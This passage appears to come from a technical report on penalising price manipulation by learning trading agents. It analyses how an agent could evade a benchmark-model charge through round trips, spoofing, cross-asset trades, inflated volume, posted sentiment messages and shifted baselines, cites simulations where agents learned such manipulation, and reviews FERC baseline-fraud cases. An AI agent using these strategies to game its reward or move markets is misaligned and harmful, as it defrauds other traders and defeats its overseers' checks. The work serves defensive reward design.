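The data are much less informative about how long impact lasts. Hey and colleagues' best estimate of $\tau$ is 0.2 days, but getting it wrong by a factor of ten lowers $R^2$ by less than 2%. This is probably partly because no metaorder in the sample lasted more than a day, so prices recorded during execution contain little information about what happens afterwards. Hey and colleagues also point out that the impact of different orders fades at different speeds, which a single time scale cannot capture.

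Suppose the designer assumes that impact decays on a time scale of 0.2 days when the true time scale is 2 days. The fitted scale $\lambda$ hardly changes for time scales above 0.1 days, so the model's estimate of the initial impact is about right. Half a day after a quick purchase, 89% of the impact remains but the model estimates only 30%, so the true displacement is about 3 times the measured one. An agent whose contract settles at the end of the day can buy in the morning, lose only a ninth of the effect and avoid most of the charge. If the weight is 1.25 times the tied position, the gain exceeds the charge once purchase and settlement are about a tenth of a day apart.

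If the model instead overestimates how long price impact lasts, using 2 days when the true figure is 0.2, it penalises this early purchase too heavily. But the agent can sell ten lots in the morning and buy ten back just before settlement. By then the sale's effect has mostly faded, so the purchase lifts the price well above the no-agent price. The model still subtracts most of the sale's effect from the purchase's, so the true displacement is about twice the measured one. This works if the penalty applies only to the price at settlement, because a penalty at every step would also cover the morning sale.

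A good statistical fit can therefore hide an error that matters a great deal for money. Hey and colleagues show this for an ordinary trader who acts on forecasts that fade over a time $\theta$. If the trader uses $\hat\tau$ when the true time scale is $\tau$, its profit as a fraction of the best possible is approximately

$$\frac{1}{c}\,x^{1/c}\,(1 + c - x), \qquad x = \frac{1 + \hat{\tau}/\theta}{1 + \tau/\theta}$$

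and this turns negative once $x$ exceeds $1 + c$. With their estimates of $c$ and $\tau$ and forecasts that fade over one day, the trader starts losing money when $\hat\tau$ passes about 0.78 days, less than four times the true value. At ten times the true value, it loses about 14 times what it could have earned. (Their conclusion blames a model in which impact fades too fast, but in the formula the losses come from a large $\hat\tau$, which means slow fading.)

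Traders are advised to err towards a shorter time scale for impact decay and a less concave impact function, since both lead to more cautious trading. The same settings make a manipulation penalty lenient, because a shorter time scale understates the remaining impact of earlier trades and too little concavity understates the impact of small orders. A designer who borrowed a trading desk's model to estimate the no-agent price could introduce both biases without knowing it.

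### Round trips

So far the agent has mostly kept what it bought, but it can also sell everything again and leave the price displaced. Some round trips make money even without a contract. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) recounts that Huberman and Stanzl (2004) reserved the term "price manipulation" for these round trips, a narrower meaning than the everyday one.

Suppose an order for $n$ lots permanently moves the price by $\sqrt{n}$ cents and trades at the average of the prices before and after it. An agent buys one lot four times. Each purchase raises the price by 1 cent, so the agent pays 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 cents above the starting price, or 8 cents in total. It then sells all four lots in a single order. The price falls by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ cents, from 4 cents above the starting price to 2, so the agent receives 3 cents above the starting price for each lot, or 12 cents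 in total. It has made 4 cents and holds no lots. If every lot moved the price by 1 cent regardless of order size, the sale would return the price to its starting level and bring in 8 cents, leaving no profit.

Gatheral (2010) proved the general version, which *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) restates. Linear permanent impact rules out profitable round trips, whatever the temporary costs of trading. If permanent impact is nonlinear, a profitable round trip always exists when there are no temporary costs, but such costs can use up the profit.

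For an agent with a tied position, the 2 cents left in the price matter more than the 4 cents of trading profit. In a benchmark model with linear permanent impact, the estimated displacement depends only on the net quantity bought. That quantity is zero after any round trip, so the penalty is also zero. At $H = 100$ the agent earns 200 cents on the contract plus 4 cents from trading, and raising the penalty weight does not reduce this profit.

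The square-root law does not show that real markets offer this opportunity. The law describes only an average, and quite different mechanisms produce the same curve. In Hey and colleagues' model, the power applies to the running total of trades, so buying four lots and promptly selling them returns the total to zero and the price to where it started. In the four-lot example, the square root applies to each order separately, and the price stays up. Two benchmark models could therefore predict the same average price path for a large purchase but differ on whether a round trip leaves the price changed.

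Theorists have moved towards models that keep price impact concave but rule out the free profit. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* proposes one. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) contains another, in which the price responds linearly to net order flow and the concavity comes from incoming orders that oppose the price move. Its proof that round trips never have a negative expected cost applies to costs measured in log price, not ordinary price units, and doesn't cover cases in which a preliminary trade makes a later one cheaper.

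*Optimal trade execution in an order book model with stochastic liquidity parameters* (2020) finds no profitable round trips from an undisturbed price when the depth of the book varies at random. Once the price has been disturbed, such round trips can exist, because a trader can profit from its expected move back. A designer who tested for them only from an undisturbed price would conclude that the trading cost $C(q)$ is never negative. An agent could then wait for someone else's large order to move the price and trade on the recovery.

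### Round trips that agents learned

Tsaknaki and colleagues put their learning agent in a market where a profitable round trip was possible. Each order's permanent effect on the price grows with the order's size to the power of 0.1, which is far more concave than the square root. The reward had the sign error described earlier and no penalty for price impact. The results at all three levels of volatility are below, in units of 0.0001.

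| Strategy | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 11 | 5* | 5* |
| Model fitted to 500 executions | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Model fitted to 5,000 executions | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Optimiser with true parameters | 48 | 25 | 23* |
| Best two-speed plan, true parameters | 32 | 14 | 13* |

An asterisk marks an average that differs from zero at the 5% level over 1,000 test runs. The two rows for fitted models show averages over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure, each with its own test, so they have no single significance level.

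At a volatility of 0.003, the agent made a small profit, while the model fitted to 500 executions lost heavily. The model fitted to 5,000 executions roughly broke even, and at the lowest volatility it earned more than the agent. The agent never came close to the best plan. Its profit at 0.003 was a fifth of the optimiser's average profit with the true parameters, and it passed the significance test only because its results varied much less from run to run.

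The highest volatility is the realistic one, because Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on Microsoft's share price in April 2018. At that volatility, no strategy made a statistically significant profit, even with the true parameters.

The paper's text does not always match its table. The text describes the two-speed plan as significant at 0.003, but the table gives p = 0.07. It describes the model fitted to 5,000 executions the same way, although only 5% of the repetitions rejected zero profit, about what chance alone would produce. For the lowest volatility, the text reports that the model fitted to 500 executions beat the agent, but in the table it was the model fitted to 5,000. The figures above come from the table.

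Their parameter estimates also show how much a benchmark model fitted to the same data would miss. At a volatility of 0.003, the exponent estimated from 500 executions was 0.79, while the true exponent was 0.1, so the fitted market was much closer to linear than the true one. If an agent bought half a unit in each of 20 steps and then sold all ten units at once, a benchmark model with these estimates would measure about 31% of the displacement left at the end. With 5,000 executions, the estimated exponent was 0.48 and the measured share would rise to about 65%. The penalty weight would have to exceed 3.2 times the tied position in the first case and about 1.5 times in the second.

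This suggests that an agent may learn a market's true response better than its benchmark model does. The experiment did not test this directly, because it had no benchmark model and no charge, and the agent's buy-first pattern was also largely due to the faulty reward. But there are general reasons to expect it. A benchmark model has to be accurate for every trade the agent might make, whereas the agent needs only one sequence of trades for which the charge is too small. The agent also doesn't have to work out the price impact separately, since its reward already combines the gain on the contract with the charge. And its exploratory trades are partly random, which protects it from much of the confounding in historical data. The main reason for doubt is noise. At realistic volatility, 500 episodes were too few for the agent to find a profit that certainly existed, and a designer with plenty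 of data could estimate the market's response better than an agent with little.

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) reports much larger profits from a market with square-root impact. The market has 20,000 small traders, most of whom tend to buy after the price has risen, and one institution run by a small neural network. An evolutionary search tuned the network by repeatedly varying the versions that earned the most. The trained institution went through 8 to 11 cycles in 2,000 simulated days. In each cycle, it bought for about 26 days, pushed the price up for 38, sold for 130 and then waited for the price to recover. Its average return over 20 test runs was 37.7%.

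During the push, the institution bought and sold at the same time, which is called wash trading. The modellers assume that wash trades raise the price, though they leave the institution's holdings unchanged. A benchmark model that works from net purchases would therefore attribute no price impact to them. The institution did not depend on wash trading. When Zhou and colleagues switched off its price effect without retraining the network, the average number of cycles fell from 9 to 7.7 and the return rose slightly, from 36.7% to 39.7%.

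The claim in the title has weaker support than the simulation results. Zhou and colleagues base it on a simplified set of equations in which sustained cycles vanish if impact is linear, and they report no agent trained under linear impact. They also contradict themselves, writing in the abstract that linear impact makes the market of small traders unconditionally stable and in the body that it makes the same market unstable at moderate levels of herding. Even if the equations are right about cycles, they don't show whether manipulation is profitable, because institutions with slightly too little capital for sustained cycles still learned profitable strategies under square-root impact.

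The main text also gives the final return as the reward, but the supplement mentions a bonus for completing cycles. Retraining without the bonus still produced 6 to 11 cycles, so the behaviour did not depend on it. The paper is useful evidence that an agent can learn to move prices for profit under square-root impact, but it doesn't show that a market with linear impact would be safe.

### Orders that influence others without executing

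A benchmark model that takes only completed trades as input misses orders that move the price without being filled. The best-known use of such orders is spoofing, in which a trader posts a large limit order, lets others react to it, and then cancels it. For example, a trader who wants to sell might post a large order to buy. Others see the demand, expect the price to rise and start buying, so the trader's sell order fills sooner.

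Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), worked out when a learning algorithm would spoof without being instructed to. They first used Nasdaq data for April 2023 to measure how traders respond to the balance of the order book. They call the book buy-heavy when at least twice as many shares wait at the best bid as at the best offer, and sell-heavy when the reverse holds. In Apple shares, orders to buy immediately arrived about nine times as often when the book was buy-heavy as when it was sell-heavy. In Cisco shares, an order to sell at the best offer had a 17.7% chance of filling within five seconds in a buy-heavy book and a 6.7% chance in a sell-heavy one.

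In their model, an algorithm makes decisions for a market maker, a trader who earns money by offering both to buy and to sell. At each step the algorithm can post a small or a large limit order on either side, trade immediately, or do nothing. A large order tilts the order book at the next step. Spoofing takes two actions, a large order on one side followed immediately by an order on the other. The reward is the change in wealth minus $\alpha q^2$, where $q$ is the inventory and $\alpha$ sets how much the market maker dislikes holding it.

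Spoofing is provably part of the best strategy for some values of $\alpha$ if the chances of filling an order meet two conditions. First, sell orders must fill most often in a buy-heavy book and least often in a sell-heavy one, and buy orders must do the opposite. Second, sell orders must be more likely to fill than buy orders in a buy-heavy book, and less likely in a sell-heavy one. All six stocks tested met both conditions, whether the algorithm acted every five seconds, every second or every half second.

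The algorithm won't learn to spoof if $\alpha$ is high enough, because the large order might fill and leave it with unwanted inventory. It also stops spoofing as the gap between the best bid and the best offer shrinks towards zero, since limit orders then earn almost nothing. For most of the stocks, the conditions for spoofing still hold even if a large order fails to tilt the book 20–50% of the time. For Cisco and Intel, they hold only for failure rates up to 4–20%.

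These results describe the best strategy and assume that the algorithm finds it. They also provide little evidence about price displacement, because the model assumes that a spoof order changes the chance that other orders fill but not the price. Cartea and colleagues do note that the balance of the book helps to predict price moves. Some of that relationship may be confounding, because the same news can prompt traders to post bids and to buy outright. But if prices respond at all to the posted orders, an agent with a tied position can raise the price with orders that never trade, and a charge based on completed trades will be zero.

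A designer could also fit the benchmark model to posted and cancelled orders, but most cancellations are not manipulative. When the Apple book was balanced, traders posted about seven buy orders per second and cancelled about six. A model fitted to all of them would learn the average effect of an ordinary cancelled order, which is probably tiny, and apply it to the agent's large, well-timed one. This is the same problem as in thin hours, except that a much smaller share of the data comes from orders like the agent's.

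Even a perfect benchmark model can miss the price impact of two spoofing agents. In Cartea and colleagues' extension to two market makers, two large orders on the same side tilt the book exactly as much as one. Suppose both agents post large orders to buy and the price rises. Removing either agent leaves the book just as tilted, so each agent's no-agent price includes the rise the other would have caused alone. Neither agent has any true displacement under the definition used here, although together they moved the price. A designer who runs several agents would have to remove them all at once to see the effect, and then decide how to divide the charge between them.

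### Linked assets

An agent can also move the price of its contract's underlying asset by trading a different asset. Traders who see one bank's shares rise may raise their prices for other banks' shares, and buying an index future encourages others to buy the shares in the index. The effect of trades in one asset on the price of another is called cross-impact. A benchmark model that covers only the agent's trades in the underlying asset treats all cross-impact as if it came from the market.

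Suppose the agent in the first example buys a related share instead, and each lot raises the price behind the contract by 0.3 cents. The contract gains 30 cents per lot and the charge is zero. If trading $q$ lots again costs $2.5q^2$ cents, the agent buys six lots, moves the price by 1.8 cents and makes a profit of 90 cents. That is less than it made in the thin hours, but the designer can't reduce it by raising the weight on the charge.

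Adding the related assets to the model raises the problem of round trips again, now across several assets at once. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* studies a market in which trades in each asset can move the price of every other, and a round trip must end with no position in any of them. The paper examines whether cross-impact can make such round trips profitable even when each asset's own price impact allows no profitable ones. Checking each asset separately doesn't rule this out.

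Options are a special case because their value depends directly on the price of another asset. In *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025), an options dealer trades the underlying asset to limit its risk, and those trades move the asset's price. The paper proves that its model excludes profitable round trips in the underlying asset, as well as gains from a preliminary trade that makes a later one more profitable. Both proofs cover only the profit from trading the underlying asset. They leave out changes in the value of the options, from which an agent with a tied position would profit. In the reward's notation, such proofs can show that $C(q)$ is never negative, but they don't limit $H \cdot I(q)$.

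Covering every link among fifty assets also means estimating 2,450 cross-effects, counting each direction separately, and most are likely to be too small to distinguish from noise. Statisticians often set such estimates to zero because this improves the average forecast. In a benchmark model, each truly positive effect that is set to zero gives the agent a way to move the price without being penalised, and the agent can use many of them at once.

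## Moving the data from which the benchmark is computed

The benchmark models in the last section mostly estimated how far the agent's own trades had moved the price. A designer can also predict the no-agent price from other market data, such as earlier prices or the price of a related asset, and penalise the agent for the gap between that prediction and the actual price. This avoids estimating price impact, but the agent's actions can change the data.

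Write $x_q$ for the inputs recorded while the agent trades, $x_0$ for the inputs the market would have produced without it, and $g$ for the formula that turns inputs into an estimate. The impact gap then has two parts:

$$I(q) - \hat{I}(q) = \big[g(x_q) - g(x_0)\big] + \big[g(x_0) - P_0\big]$$

Here $g(x_0) - P_0$ is the model's ordinary prediction error, and $g(x_q) - g(x_0)$ is the shift the agent causes in the estimate. Testing the model on days when the agent stayed out of the market measures only the prediction error, so a model could pass that test perfectly even if the agent can move its estimate.

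The reward gives the agent a strong incentive to move the data from which the benchmark is computed. When the penalty weight equals the tied position $H$ and the price is above the estimate, the contract in effect pays out on the estimate, which then acts as a second reference price. At a higher weight, the agent loses on every cent by which the price exceeds the estimate, but it still gains $H$ for every cent by which it raises both together.

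Each of the usual inputs is within the agent's reach.

| Input | How the agent's conduct reaches it | Result for an agent that wants a high price |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier prices | The record includes prices its own trades have moved | The estimate follows the price up |
| Volume | It trades with itself, or prompts others to trade | Predicted price impact falls |
| Volatility | It steadies the price while the model measures volatility | Predicted price impact falls |
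| Related assets | It trades them too | The estimate rises with them |
| Other traders' orders | Others react to its trades, or to orders it posts and cancels | The reaction counts as news |
| News and sentiment | It posts messages, or journalists write about the rise it caused | The estimate rises with the mood |

### Prices, related assets and volume

Suppose the model's estimate moves 20% of the way to the last price at each step. The agent pushes the price up by 1 cent a step, and the effect lasts. The estimate rises faster as the distance between it and the price grows. When the distance reaches 5 cents, the estimate rises by 20% of 5, or 1 cent a step, so the distance stops growing. After 100 steps, the true displacement is 100 cents and the measured displacement is 5. If the agent then waits ten steps, the measured displacement falls to about half a cent.

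With a tied position and a weight of 100, the contract gains 10,000 cents and the charge at the end of the push is 500 cents. If each 1-cent push takes one lot, the agent buys 100 lots at an average of about 50 cents above the no-agent price. This costs it roughly 5,000 cents, so it keeps about 4,500 cents after the charge.

More generally, a steady push of $s$ cents a step against an estimate that closes a fraction $a$ of the distance leaves a measured displacement of

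$$\frac{s}{a}\left(1 - (1-a)^n\right)$$

after $n$ steps. A slower push therefore produces a smaller charge for the same final displacement. To measure about four-fifths of the 100-cent push, the designer would have to reduce $a$ from 20% to 0.4%. The estimate would then need more than 170 steps to absorb half of a price move caused by real news.

Charging at every step works better against this push. The measured displacements over the 100 steps add up to 480 cents, so the total charge is 48,000 cents against a gain of 10,000. But the model cannot separate the agent's push from news. If news moves the price by 10 cents, an agent that hasn't traded still pays for 10 cents at the first step, 8 at the next, and so on, for a total of 50. It could reduce this charge by trading against the news to hold the price near its old level, but that would distort the price.

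An agent can manipulate the estimated no-agent price through a related asset, even though that asset may seem a safer input because the agent's contract does not depend on it. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.8 cents for each cent the related asset rises. If the agent lifts the price behind its contract by 10 cents, the measured displacement is 10 cents. If it also lifts the related asset by 5 cents, the estimate rises by 4 cents and the measured displacement falls to 6. The true displacement is still 10 cents, and the related asset's price is now distorted by 5.

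At a weight of 100, the 5-cent push saves the agent 400 cents in charges. Suppose moving the related asset by $y$ cents costs $8y^2$, so this push costs 200. If the designer raises the weight, the agent can limit its lift of the first asset to 4 cents, which makes the measured displacement zero. With a tied position of 100, it then gains 400 on the contract, spends 200 on the related asset, and has 200 left to cover its trading in the first one. Because the measured displacement is zero, this result is the same at any weight. Combining benchmark models with separate inputs would at least force the agent to move more than one input.

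Volume matters in models that subtract an estimate of price impact from the actual price. One version of the square-root law, which Thumm and Chen use as a comparison in their experiments, is

$$\hat{I} = 0.7\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

where $\sigma$ is volatility, $Q$ the size of the order and $V$ the volume traded. With a volatility of 100 cents and an order of 1% of volume, the predicted impact is 7 cents. If recorded volume is four times as high, the prediction halves to 3.5 cents.

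An agent can raise recorded volume by trading with itself. Assume these trades don't affect the price or give other traders extra orders to trade against, so the true impact of the main order stays at 7 cents. To quadruple a full day's volume, the agent would have to trade 300 times the size of its order, and even small fees would probably make this unprofitable. Inflating the volume would cost much less if the model used only the last five minutes. The agent also needs far less than a fourfold increase. At a weight 25% above the tied position, 56% more volume is enough to cut the charge to the gain on the contract, before trading costs.

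A 20% fall in measured volatility has the same effect, because the prediction is proportional to $\sigma$. The agent can keep the price steady by offering to buy and sell large quantities close to the current price, which absorbs other people's trades. Market makers do this legitimately every day, so those orders would not look suspicious. If the agent withdraws them before its main purchase, the model uses volatility measured during the quiet period to predict the impact of a trade in a less stable market.

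### Reactions counted as news

Other traders' orders are the most awkward input because some of them are responses to the agent. Traders who buy because of news are not responding to it, and their orders are needed to estimate where the price would have gone without the agent. Others buy because the agent has bought. Their orders are induced order flow, and the price rise they cause is part of the true displacement.

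Suppose each lot anyone buys raises the price by 1 cent and leads other traders to buy half a lot more. The agent buys 10 lots. Other traders then buy 5 lots, another 2.5 in response to those, and so on, for a total of 10. Meanwhile, news leads other traders to buy 6 lots, including any reaction to those purchases. The price rises by 26 cents, of which the agent caused 20.

A model that takes other traders' orders as given counts all 16 of their lots as trades that would have happened without the agent. It estimates that the price would have risen by 16 cents anyway and measures a displacement of 10 cents, half the true figure. If the designer removes other traders' orders from the inputs, the model has no information about the news and measures 26 cents. An honest agent would then also be penalised for the 6 cents caused by the news.

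Following earlier theoretical work, Thumm and Chen similarly distinguish "core" flow, which comes from information, from "reaction" flow, which arises inside the market. A real exchange records only the total of the two.

Paired simulation solves the problem if the simulated traders react to each other, but not if the simulator replays recorded orders, as many trading tests do. Recorded orders arrive as they did on the original day whatever the agent does, so the paired run leaves out how other traders would have reacted in a real market. The measured displacement then includes only the agent's direct effect on the order book.

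### An agent that controls its own posts

News and sentiment are harder to influence by trading, but an agent with access to a language model can publish text, as the agent in Byrd's simulation did. Byrd replayed five days of recorded Nasdaq orders for nine securities and added the agent and one other trader. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose how much to buy or sell and a number between −1 and 1. The software translated that number into words such as "extremely negative" and prompted a small language model to write a social media post with that sentiment.

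The other trader followed a fixed rule. About once a minute, it sampled recent posts, used a second language model to classify them as positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the prevailing sentiment. The learning agent had no information about what its number did, and its reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value.

When the agent's posts reached the sentiment trader's feed, the agent's average profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Across all nine, it rose by 50%, from about $533 to $803. The sentiment trader's average loss increased by only 14%, from about $17 to $20, so almost none of the agent's extra profit came from that trader. The agent presumably earned it by trading with the replayed orders at prices the sentiment trader had moved.

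The 50% figure is uncertain. Byrd reports no significance test, and profits varied so much that the standard error of the difference would be about $200 if all the runs were independent. Both conditions used the same trading days, which may make the comparison more precise. The agent also traded in the same hour of data it had trained on, against a sentiment trader that could not learn to distrust the posts. Byrd suggests replacing that trader with one that can learn to do so.

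Suppose a benchmark model takes sentiment as an input. In its training data, a half-point rise in the sentiment score came with a 10-cent rise in price, largely because good news raised both. The agent's posts raise the score by half a point with no news behind them, and readers respond by pushing the price up 6 cents. The model's estimate of the no-agent price still rises by 10 cents. The agent can then buy enough to lift the price another 4 cents, and the measured displacement will be zero, although the agent has actually moved the price by 10 cents.

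Without a charge, posts help the agent only if traders act on them. A charge computed from this benchmark model would penalise one kind of manipulation but encourage another, because posts would lower the charge on the agent's purchases even if no trader read them.

Once an agent can publish posts, the no-agent price must exclude the effects of its posts as well as its trades. If it excludes only the trades, any price rise caused by the posts counts as part of the market, and the agent is not penalised for it even if the benchmark model is perfect.

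### Inflated baselines in electricity markets

Companies have shifted estimates of this kind in practice. US grid operators pay some large customers to use less electricity when demand is high. An operator cannot observe how much a customer would otherwise have used, so it estimates a baseline from past consumption and pays for the difference between that baseline and actual use. A customer that inflates its baseline can collect payments without using less electricity.

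The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, has pursued several such cases. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) concerns a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, which joined New England's programme in 2007. The mill used about 95 megawatts and normally generated almost all of it on site. The operator calculated the baseline from the power the mill took from the grid over five business days. On those days the mill turned down its generator and bought replacement power, at an extra cost of about $120,000. It then resumed normal operation and claimed the difference as a reduction.

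FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), against the consultancy that proposed the plan, explains why the inflated baseline lasted. The operator updated baselines every day with a weighted average but left out any day when it had accepted the customer's offer to cut consumption. The rule was presumably meant to keep customers from lowering their own baselines when they really cut back. The consultancy offered a cut on almost every working day at the lowest permitted price, and the operator nearly always accepted, so the baseline hardly moved for six months.

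Electricity customers paid about $3.3 million for reductions that never happened. The mill received $2.8 million of this, nearly 24 times what the scheme cost it. It admitted the underlying facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) settled a case against a second mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, over alleged fraud in the same programme. According to FERC's list of enforcement outcomes, the consultancy and its managing member settled in 2020 for penalties of about $1.3 million. FERC had originally imposed $7.5 million on the consultancy alone.

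In a later Midwest case, the gas company Linde followed the formula more closely. In FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024), Linde accepted that it had planned consumption at an Indiana plant around a baseline with a 45-day look-back. The operator again normally excluded days with accepted offers from the baseline. Linde worked out that seven days of high consumption would set the baseline for the next 38. Between December 2019 and February 2022, its high-consumption periods averaged 6.5 days and its low-consumption periods averaged 41. From 2020 it also ran equipment solely to use more electricity, and released the resulting gases into the air.

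Linde agreed to give up $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty, without admitting or denying a violation. It had allegedly broken the grid operator's rules by not reducing its consumption in response to the accepted offers.

These schemes show that firms will spend money to shift an estimate when their payoff depends on it, but people planned them, so they are not evidence of what a learning agent would discover. The mill earned money when its consumption was below the baseline, and a trading agent saves money when the price is close to the model's estimate, so each gains from a higher estimate. A market estimate should be harder to shift, because an agent controls only some of the trades, whereas a factory controls its own meter. An agent would also have to find the plan by trial, and would probably miss one like Linde's if its training episodes were shorter than the model's look-back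 period.

### Freezing the inputs

A designer can stop later trades from affecting the estimate by using only data from before the agent starts, as Thumm and Chen's network does. Induced orders then cannot be mistaken for news, and the measured displacement from the 100-step push would be 100 cents.

As the electricity cases show, a freeze preserves the effects of whatever the agent did beforehand, so an agent that trades every day can push the price today and start tomorrow with a higher estimate. The designer could require a pause before each freeze, but how long it must last depends on how fast price impact decays. In Hey and colleagues' model, a one-day pause removes about 91% of the effect of earlier trades if the time scale is 0.2 days, but only about 21% if it is 2 days. Their data could barely distinguish time scales that far apart.

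The larger problem is that frozen inputs become stale when real news arrives. Suppose news between the freeze and settlement moves the price by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 100 cents. An agent that does nothing has an average measured displacement of 79.8 cents, because the charge uses the absolute value of the displacement. If the agent always pushes the price up by 10 cents, the average rises to 80.2 cents.

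A 10-cent push therefore adds only 0.4 cents to the average measured displacement. The push increases the charge after good news, but after bad news it moves the price back towards the frozen estimate and reduces the charge, so the two effects nearly cancel. The weight would have to be about 25 times the tied position to make the push unprofitable before trading costs. Even that weight would not deter an agent that waits for the news and pushes only after the price falls, because the agent then gains on the contract and also lowers the charge.

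A charge without the absolute value would fix the averaging problem, because the 10-cent push would add the full 10 cents regardless of the news. But it would pay the agent whenever the price fell below the estimate. At any weight above the tied position, the agent could profit by pushing the price down, provided the trading cost was low enough. The designer would therefore need to know the tied position accurately and keep the weight close to it.

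### Taking the agent out of the data

Another remedy is to keep the inputs current but remove the agent's own activity from them. This is straightforward for volume and posts if the designer has a complete log of the agent's actions. Subtracting the agent's trades with itself corrects the volume figure. Excluding its posts removes their direct effect on sentiment, though other people's replies and reposts remain.

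Excluding the agent's own trades from the data removes very little of its effect on prices. Once the agent's purchases have lifted the price by 30 cents, everyone else trades 30 cents higher too. If the agent makes one trade in ten, the other nine are still in the model's data at the raised price.

Removing the orders the agent induced would correct for those reactions, but the data doesn't show which orders those are. To identify them, the designer needs to know what others would have bought without the agent. That is nearly the same problem as estimating the price without the agent, which is what the benchmark model was meant to do. The designer can assume that a fixed share of the orders following the agent's trades were reactions to them. If the assumed share is too high, an agent that happens to buy on the same news as everyone else is penalised for their orders.

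### Borrowing from the design of reference prices

In *Robust Benchmark Design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2014) study how to choose a price formula when the people supplying the data profit from the result. In their model, an administrator publishes a reference price, or benchmark, computed as a weighted sum of transaction prices. The weight on each transaction can depend only on its size. The administrator wants the benchmark to estimate fair value with the smallest average squared error, but knows that some traders hold positions tied to the benchmark and will trade at distorted prices if doing so is profitable.

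A simplified version shows why trade size matters. Buying $s$ units at $z$ above fair value costs $sz$. If the formula gives the trade a weight $f(s)$, the reference price rises by $f(s)z$, which is worth $H f(s) z$ to the trader. Manipulation therefore pays when

$$H \cdot f(s) > s$$

If the benchmark weights 100 transactions equally, a one-unit trade has a weight of 1/100, so any trader whose position tied to the benchmark exceeds 100 units gains by distorting that trade's price. Under a volume-weighted average over 10,000 units, the same trade has a weight of 1/10,000. Manipulation is then profitable only if the tied position exceeds 10,000 units, whatever the size of the trade.

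Duffie and Dworczak prove that a robust formula must give almost no weight to small transactions. The weight rises with size but flattens out, and in many cases is constant above a threshold. The cap limits the influence of traders with the largest positions tied to the benchmark, who have the most reason to distort a big trade. This weighting works only if the administrator can tell when someone has split a large trade into smaller ones to collect more weight. If splitting is undetectable, the best formula of this type is the ordinary volume-weighted average. The published version, *Robust benchmark design* (2021), also identifies the only linear formula that is robust to a certain form of collusion among traders, which would matter to a designer running many copies of one agent.

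Making the benchmark more robust to manipulation makes it less accurate, because small trades also contain information about fair value. Duffie and Dworczak find that the most accurate formula usually leaves some chance of manipulation, and that a formula that eliminates it can be worse overall. They also show that manipulation is unavoidable when the gain from moving the reference price is large compared with the cost of distorting trades and the size and number of transactions.

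The theory applies closely to a benchmark model, since at a weight of $H$ the agent's contract effectively settles on the estimate. A designer might, for example, replace the last price in the 20% rule with a volume-weighted average. But in Duffie and Dworczak's model, a manipulator distorts only the price of its own transaction. In a market with lasting price impact, everyone else's later trades also take place at the distorted price, and the agent pays nothing for those trades.

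The difference can be large. In the earlier example, the agent buys 100 lots and moves the price up by 100 cents. Suppose others trade 900 lots evenly over the same period. The agent overpays by about 50 cents per lot, or 5,000 cents in total. If only its own trades, a tenth of the volume, were at raised prices, the average would rise by 5 cents and the agent would need a tied position above 1,000 to profit. Because the other 900 lots also trade at the raised prices, the average rises by 50 cents and a tied position above 100 is enough. This effect on other traders' prices may help explain why Shearer and colleagues' simulated manipulator could profit against a volume-weighted average that theorists had considered fairly robust.

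### Giving no credit for a shifted estimate

The remedies so far are meant to make the estimate harder to move. A designer could also change the reward so that moving the estimate does not help the agent. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) represents an agent's decision, its reward and the variables between them as a network of arrows from causes to effects. The diagram shows which quantities the agent could have a reason to control. In this case, one chain of arrows runs from the agent's trades to the benchmark model's inputs, then to the estimate, the charge and the reward. While that chain is intact, the agent may have a reason to manipulate the inputs.

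Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose cutting such a chain inside the reward calculation. They call a part of the world "delicate state" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, and give the market price of an asset as an example. They calculate the reward for the agent's action as if the delicate state had the value it would have had under some default action.

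Applied to the inputs, with not trading as the default, the charge becomes

$$w \cdot |P - g(x_0)|$$

The actual price still reflects the agent's trades, but the estimate uses the inputs the market would have produced without those trades. The shift $g(x_q) - g(x_0)$ drops out of the impact gap, so the agent gains nothing by lifting a related asset or posting cheerful messages to raise the estimate. The model's prediction error remains, and the agent can still time its trades for when the error favours it.

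Finding $x_0$ is difficult. The designer's own log may be nearly enough for posts, but for prices and other traders' orders, $x_0$ is another unobserved quantity. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot generally measure effects along chosen chains, except over a single step. A designer could place small random trades and see how the inputs respond one step later, but a 100-step push works through a long series of reactions. In a simulator, a paired run provides $x_0$, but it also provides the true no-agent price, so the designer can penalise the true displacement and drop the benchmark model.

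The method also removes only the agent's incentive to shift the estimate, and the agent may still shift it as a side effect of trades it makes for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part of the world to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do much harm. They have no general way to prove this, and their experiments concerned content recommendation, not trading. A busy market might be stable in this sense, because ordinary trades barely affect the estimate's inputs. In a thinly traded market, an agent with no incentive to move the estimate could still move it a long way by filling a large order.

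## How training widens the gap between measured and true displacement

Even if a designer stops the agent from gaining by shifting the benchmark model's inputs, the model's prediction error remains. That error matters more when the agent's trades are related to it, and training encourages this because the reward contains the error and training favours whatever raises the reward.

### Two terms in one reward

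Call the reward the agent would earn under a perfect benchmark model its true penalised reward:

$$R = H \cdot I(q) - C(q) - w \cdot |I(q)|$$

The measured reward $\hat{R}$ is the same except that the charge uses measured displacement. When both displacements are positive,

$$\hat{R} = R + w \cdot \big[I(q) - \hat{I}(q)\big]$$

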